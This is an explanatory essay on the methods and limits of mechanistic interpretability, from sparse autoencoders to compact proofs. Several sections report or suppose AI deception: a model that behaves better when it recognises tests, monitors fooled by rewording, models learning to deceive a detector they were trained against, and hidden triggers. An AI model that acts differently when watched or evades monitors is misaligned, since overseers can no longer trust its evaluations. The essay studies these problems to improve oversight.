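The methods have been applied to models of very different sizes. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but covers every layer. Its SAEs for the 27-billion-weight model have about 80,000 latents in each of 64 layers, or roughly 5 million in total.

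*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies parameter decomposition to Qwen3 8B, but only to one matrix in one of its 36 layers.

| Method | Model | What the method covers |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion weights | selected activations |
| SAE | Qwen3.5 27B | activations at every layer |
| Transcoder | Pythia 1.4B | one MLP layer at a time |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not public | the MLP layers, with attention patterns fixed |
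| Parameter decomposition | Qwen3 8B | one matrix |
| Parameter decomposition | 67 million weights | all attention and MLP matrices |

In a post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Experiments by Cao and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. The researchers showed a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one that belonged to another piece, and asked it to find the intruder. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, the pieces from Braun and colleagues' method scored 0.20, the same as guessing, while those from the new method scored 0.62.

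Cao and colleagues improved on the older method by training the pieces together with an SAE-like dictionary, so that each piece is active exactly when its latent is. They also dropped the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because it gave mixed or negative results in their tests. This makes the pieces easier to label in a large model, but it removes the main reason to think of them as parts of the network's own mechanism. Because the method has as many pieces as latents, it could also have the same problems with splitting and absorption as SAEs.

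### The network's own units, or useful descriptions?

Braun and colleagues think that a good decomposition could reveal the network's actual units of computation. They argue that a transcoder is a different function from the layer it replaces, so its latents are hard to relate to the layer's weights. Pieces that add up to the real weights, and that can be removed freely whenever they are unimportant, would be strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. The number of live pieces they found was stable, which supports this view. However, as a footnote in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges, one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

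On the other view, these methods produce descriptions, and several descriptions of one network can be equally good. A wide dictionary may have a latent for French cooking where a narrow dictionary has only one for French, much as two maps of a city can show different amounts of detail. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found also fit this view. So does the network's representation of the days of the week, which can be described as a circle or as seven detectors.

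An SAE's description of a network can be useful even if another SAE would give a different, equally correct one. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They used SAEs on Pythia 70M to find 67 latents that influenced the classifier, and a person removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the classifier's worst group rose from 24% to 76%, while removing 55 random latents had no effect.

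For most SAE latents, the evidence currently favours the second view. These latents often support claims about accessibility or causal use, but identification frequently failed where researchers could check it directly. Pieces of weights are better candidates for the network's own units, though so far only in one very small model, and with known exceptions.

The difference matters more for a list that matches every unit to one task than for removing a gender bias from a classifier. Latents used to edit a classifier only have to work for that one edit, but another researcher must be able to find the listed units again when starting from a different random seed and a different dictionary size.

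## How complete an explanation can interpretability reasonably aim for?

With a complete list of neurons and their tasks, researchers could explain a whole network, trace any one behaviour, find where the network represents a given property, and choose which parts to change. They can still pursue each of these aims separately without the list. The table starts with the most ambitious aim.

| Aim | What would count as success |
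|---|---|
| A complete account of a network | It predicts how the network performs without testing it on examples. |
| A complete account of one behaviour | It predicts the behaviour on new inputs, mistakes included, and nothing outside the account matters. |
| Detecting a named property | The detector keeps to a stated error rate, even when someone rewords or disguises the input. |
| Tests and edits | The change has the intended effect and no others of importance. |

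### A complete account of a network

By a strict standard, even a few hundred weights can be too many to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies mathematical explanations of neural networks, has released a collection of test networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. In *AlgZoo* (2026), its researchers report that they more or less fully understand one with 32 weights but did not succeed with another that has 432, despite substantial effort.

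The researchers count something as an explanation if it lets them estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Their simplest example is a network with two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers and must identify the position of the smaller one, which it gets wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, the network computes a simple weighted difference of the two numbers. In four regions it is always right. In the other two, the weights on the two numbers differ by about one part in 2,048, so it fails only when the numbers are nearly equal. This gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000.

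To decide whether such an explanation is complete, they count the coincidences it relies on. Checking that a weight is positive adds one bit to the count, because a random weight would be positive half the time. The whole explanation takes about 40 bits, which is plausibly no more information than training had to put into the weights to make the network work. They therefore regard the explanation as complete.

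The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Five of its neurons have fairly clear jobs. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. After the inputs 1, 3, 2 and 5, their activations are about 3 and 2. But most of the other eleven neurons have denser connections that the researchers could not explain, and small errors in the descriptions of the first five add up. The researchers could not use their findings to estimate the network's accuracy well.

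### Why shorter explanations give weaker guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much certainty an explanation loses as it gets shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP neurons, so any difficulty in explaining them can't come from shared neurons.

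The models use a simple method. The head puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on a number that is smaller by one, and copies what it attends to. Given 20, 20, 20 and 21, it puts about 53% of its attention on the 21, slightly more than on the three 20s together. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

Gross and colleagues tried to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. The longest proof runs the model on all 16,777,216 possible inputs, which requires no understanding of how the model works. A shorter one uses the model's structure to cover many inputs at once. To show that the model is right on (5, 9, 40, 20), for example, the proof only has to check simpler inputs such as (5, 5, 40, 20) and (9, 9, 40, 20), which have the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other distinct number. There are only 87,360 combinations of these three numbers,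 each in a few different proportions.

Even shorter proofs bound the parts of the model separately, or replace some of its matrices with simple approximations.

| How the proof works | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
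| Also approximate two matrices, with careful limits on the error | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same approximations, with cruder limits on the error | 4 million | about 0% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. Only the guarantee changes, because a proof must allow for the worst possible effect of anything it leaves out. Suppose one part of a model lowers the right answer's score by 2 when the last number is 3, and another part lowers it by 2 when the last number is 50. No input meets both conditions, so the score never drops by more than 2. A proof that treats the parts separately must allow for a drop of 4. If the right answer leads by 3, the model is always correct, but the proof can't establish this.

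In a deeper network, these allowances can compound. Suppose each layer can double any error it receives, and the explanation of each layer adds an error of 0.01. In the worst case, the error after 32 layers is about 43 million. The real errors might mostly cancel out, but we can use that in a proof only if we can explain why they cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

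This problem affects any choice of units, because it comes from what the explanation omits. Better understanding still helps. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees for models whose attention more closely followed the simple rule. A short explanation can therefore give a strong guarantee if the network is simple in the way the explanation assumes.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied an MLP layer that helps a network add numbers on a clock face. Its neurons together approximate an integral, much as you can estimate an area by adding up thin strips. This explanation makes it possible to bound what the layer does without running it on every input. For a layer with 65,000 weights and 10,000 possible inputs, the number of steps would fall from about 650 million to something like 75,000. The explanation describes the whole layer and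 is much shorter than a separate description of each neuron would be. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) also obtained shorter proofs and stronger guarantees from a better explanation of a related kind of network.

Proofs about language models have been harder to build. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an attempt to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents reconstruct several layers at once. For a 33-million-weight model trained on simple stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

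Much of the error arose because several latents affected the same neuron at once. On average, the strongest latent supplied only 30% of a neuron's total input from latents. Retraining the crosscoder to concentrate this input raised the share to 60% and barely worsened reconstruction, so part of the mixing came from the choice of dictionary. Still, a different latent can dominate the same neuron on the next token, so the neuron does not necessarily have one task.

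A complete account of a large model would also be long. At 2 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B could hold about 100 gigabytes of information, as much as roughly 17 billion words of plain text. Some of this is factual knowledge that an account of the model's methods could leave out, but the account would still have to cover the rest, whichever units it used to describe the model.

### A complete account of one behaviour

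Researchers can keep explanations much shorter by covering one behaviour at a time. Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, compares old and new circuits in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A well-known circuit from 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and the analysis did not cover the MLP layers. His team's circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the older circuit came from an ordinary model rather than a weight-sparse one.

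Neither circuit is a complete explanation. Gao considers his team's test, which used average activations, weaker than causal scrubbing. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace activations with those from other inputs that their explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should not change. Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests the field can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

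It is also unclear how widely one explanation can apply. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether researchers might find an explanation for each small region of inputs but none that covers all inputs. Li and Subramani's results make this plausible, since the neuron circuits they found for different examples of the same task had little in common. Explaining a model's behavior on one prompt, or even 50 similar prompts, is therefore far from fully explaining how it adds numbers or answers questions about geography.

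### Detecting a named property

Nobody has to know what else a model represents to build a monitor that detects requests about dangerous pathogens. The monitor could use one direction, a set of neurons or a weighted sum of all the activations. Its usefulness depends on how often it is wrong, including on inputs written to evade it.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that SAE and transcoder latents can be unreliable when a sentence is reworded. They compared the 20 most active latents before and after rewording, in models from five families. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the overlap scores, averaged over layers, corresponded to 11 to 18 of the 20 latents staying the same, depending on the model and the kind of latent. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the range fell to 5 to 14. In one example, the strongest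 latents changed from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so a monitor that relied on them would have let the request through.

Some of these changes may reflect real changes in the model's computation, which a faithful description should track. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym replacements. Ladner and Althoff also retrained an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 to prove tighter limits on its reconstruction error for reworded inputs. The proven limit fell by about 90%, but they could guarantee the stability of only two or three of the top 20 latents.

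Such results are stronger evidence against using individual latents as alarms than against detection in general. A classifier trained on many rewordings could combine evidence from several directions, and researchers can measure its error rate without fully explaining the model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) are working on a related guarantee that an observation about attention on one input holds for every input within a set distance of it.

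### Tests and edits without a full account

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved especially well during them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that when Anthropic researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

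The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, but they understood enough to show that the original 0% was misleading. They obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than directions from SAEs.

The 8% is harder to interpret. If subtracting the direction only stopped the model from recognising tests, 8% is a better estimate of how often it behaves badly outside them. If the edit also disrupted the model in other ways, some of the bad behaviour could be a side effect. The DeepMind team sees distinguishing these two cases as a core difficulty. One check would be to subtract other directions of the same size and see whether the rate rises as much.

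### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

Gao favours aiming for full understanding mainly because knowing how a model works makes it easier to tell apart explanations that predict the same behaviour. For example, a model might behave well because it has good aims, or because it expects to benefit from seeming to have them. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and understanding why a safety method works would help us predict when it will stop working. His more modest next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018.

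The DeepMind team used to share the ambitious goal. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. The team now thinks these scores were weak evidence of whether SAEs were useful. It had predicted, for example, that classifiers built from a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. SAEs did help to discover unexpected things, such as a model's hidden goal.

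The team now picks a practical task, tries the simplest method first, and judges the result by whether the task gets done. It still thinks ambitious work is worth some effort but doubts it will succeed soon. Its reasons include superposition, the persistent errors of SAEs, and self-repair, in which other parts of a model make up for an ablated one. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision is probably dead.

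Critics of the practical approach worry that its usefulness is limited. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. One commenter on Gao's post argued that deeper understanding would hold up better, because developers could correct the cause of the deception. Another replied that full understanding is unattainable even for a single question, because being certain of an answer would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. The compact proofs lead to essentially the same conclusion. I find this a convincing argument against expecting certainty, but not against trying to understand more.

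*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between starting with a network's parts and looking for their roles, and starting with a role and looking for the parts that perform it. This distinction helps explain why researchers in the field can disagree so much about its prospects. Starting with the parts requires dividing the network into components, describing what each does, and checking the descriptions. All three steps have serious unsolved problems. Starting with a role doesn't require describing everything, but researchers can only find roles they think to look for.

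In 2026, ARC renewed its ambitious programme without aiming for explanations that people can understand. It had written in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that an explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided that an algorithm can use it to predict the network's behaviour. ARC's new executive director argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that networks probably have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them will be practical. The director puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and considers them worth pursuing because current safety methods might fail for much more capable systems. Goodfire, whose business depends on interpretability, is more confident in *On optimism for interpretability* that researchers can build understandable frontier systems.

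The practical approach has better evidence today, since it has already changed how developers test a leading model. But that evidence concerns problems that people had noticed. The case for seeking a more complete explanation is stronger for harmful mechanisms that nobody has thought to look for.

### Finding a property and ruling one out

Researchers can show that a network has a property with one good piece of evidence, but they need to know something about every part of the network that could contain a harmful mechanism before they can rule out all such mechanisms.

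A list that covers 99.9% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 405B would still leave out about 6,700. Shilov and colleagues found a group of only six neurons for the word after "an", and the missing 0.1% could contain more than a thousand groups of that size. Covering 99.9% is not enough if any of those groups might cause serious harm in rare circumstances.

Testing the model's behaviour does not solve this. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million. A test with 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing this behaviour. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million inputs without a failure, and the result would apply only to inputs like the ones they tested.

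ARC hopes to do better by using a network's structure. In its example, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸.

This assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a secret password triggers all three, they could occur together on one input in a million, which is a trillion times more often. Showing that no such password exists is another case of ruling something out. A researcher at ARC describes a further difficulty in a personal overview of its work from 2026. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could practically learn more from its code than from its inputs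 and outputs. If a mechanism were scrambled that thoroughly in a network's weights, nobody could practically find it by inspecting them after training. ARC therefore wants to record the structure as training creates it, but does not yet know how.

Researchers could rule out harm without describing every part of a model if they could prove that all the unexplained parts together can change the output only slightly. However, this kind of bound failed for the 33-million-weight model. With current methods, ruling out every harmful mechanism in a large model still requires something close to a complete account.

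### Which aims need one neuron per task?

Detection and editing work almost as well even if neurons share tasks. The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 did not have to match any single neuron, and a classifier can combine any number of neurons. Sharing makes it somewhat harder to explain a single behaviour. Researchers can still trace the behaviour to a few hundred neurons, but changing those neurons may affect other behaviours, so they have to test for side effects.

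The lack of a distinct task for each neuron matters most when the goal is a complete explanation. If each neuron had one task, researchers could check the 6.7 million neurons of Llama 3.1 405B one at a time. When tasks belong to groups of neurons, researchers also have to work out which groups to check, and there are about 10³⁸ possible groups of six. Better units, such as pieces of the weights, could make this search unnecessary, but only if they account for nearly everything the network does.

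Even a perfect list of neurons and tasks would not rule out deception. The researcher at ARC considers checking a model one neuron at a time, since a single neuron can't be deceptive, but rejects the idea because deception depends on how the parts interact. One neuron might detect that the model is being tested, another might represent what the testers want to see, and a third might promote that answer. Each neuron would have one clear task, and no label would look alarming on its own.
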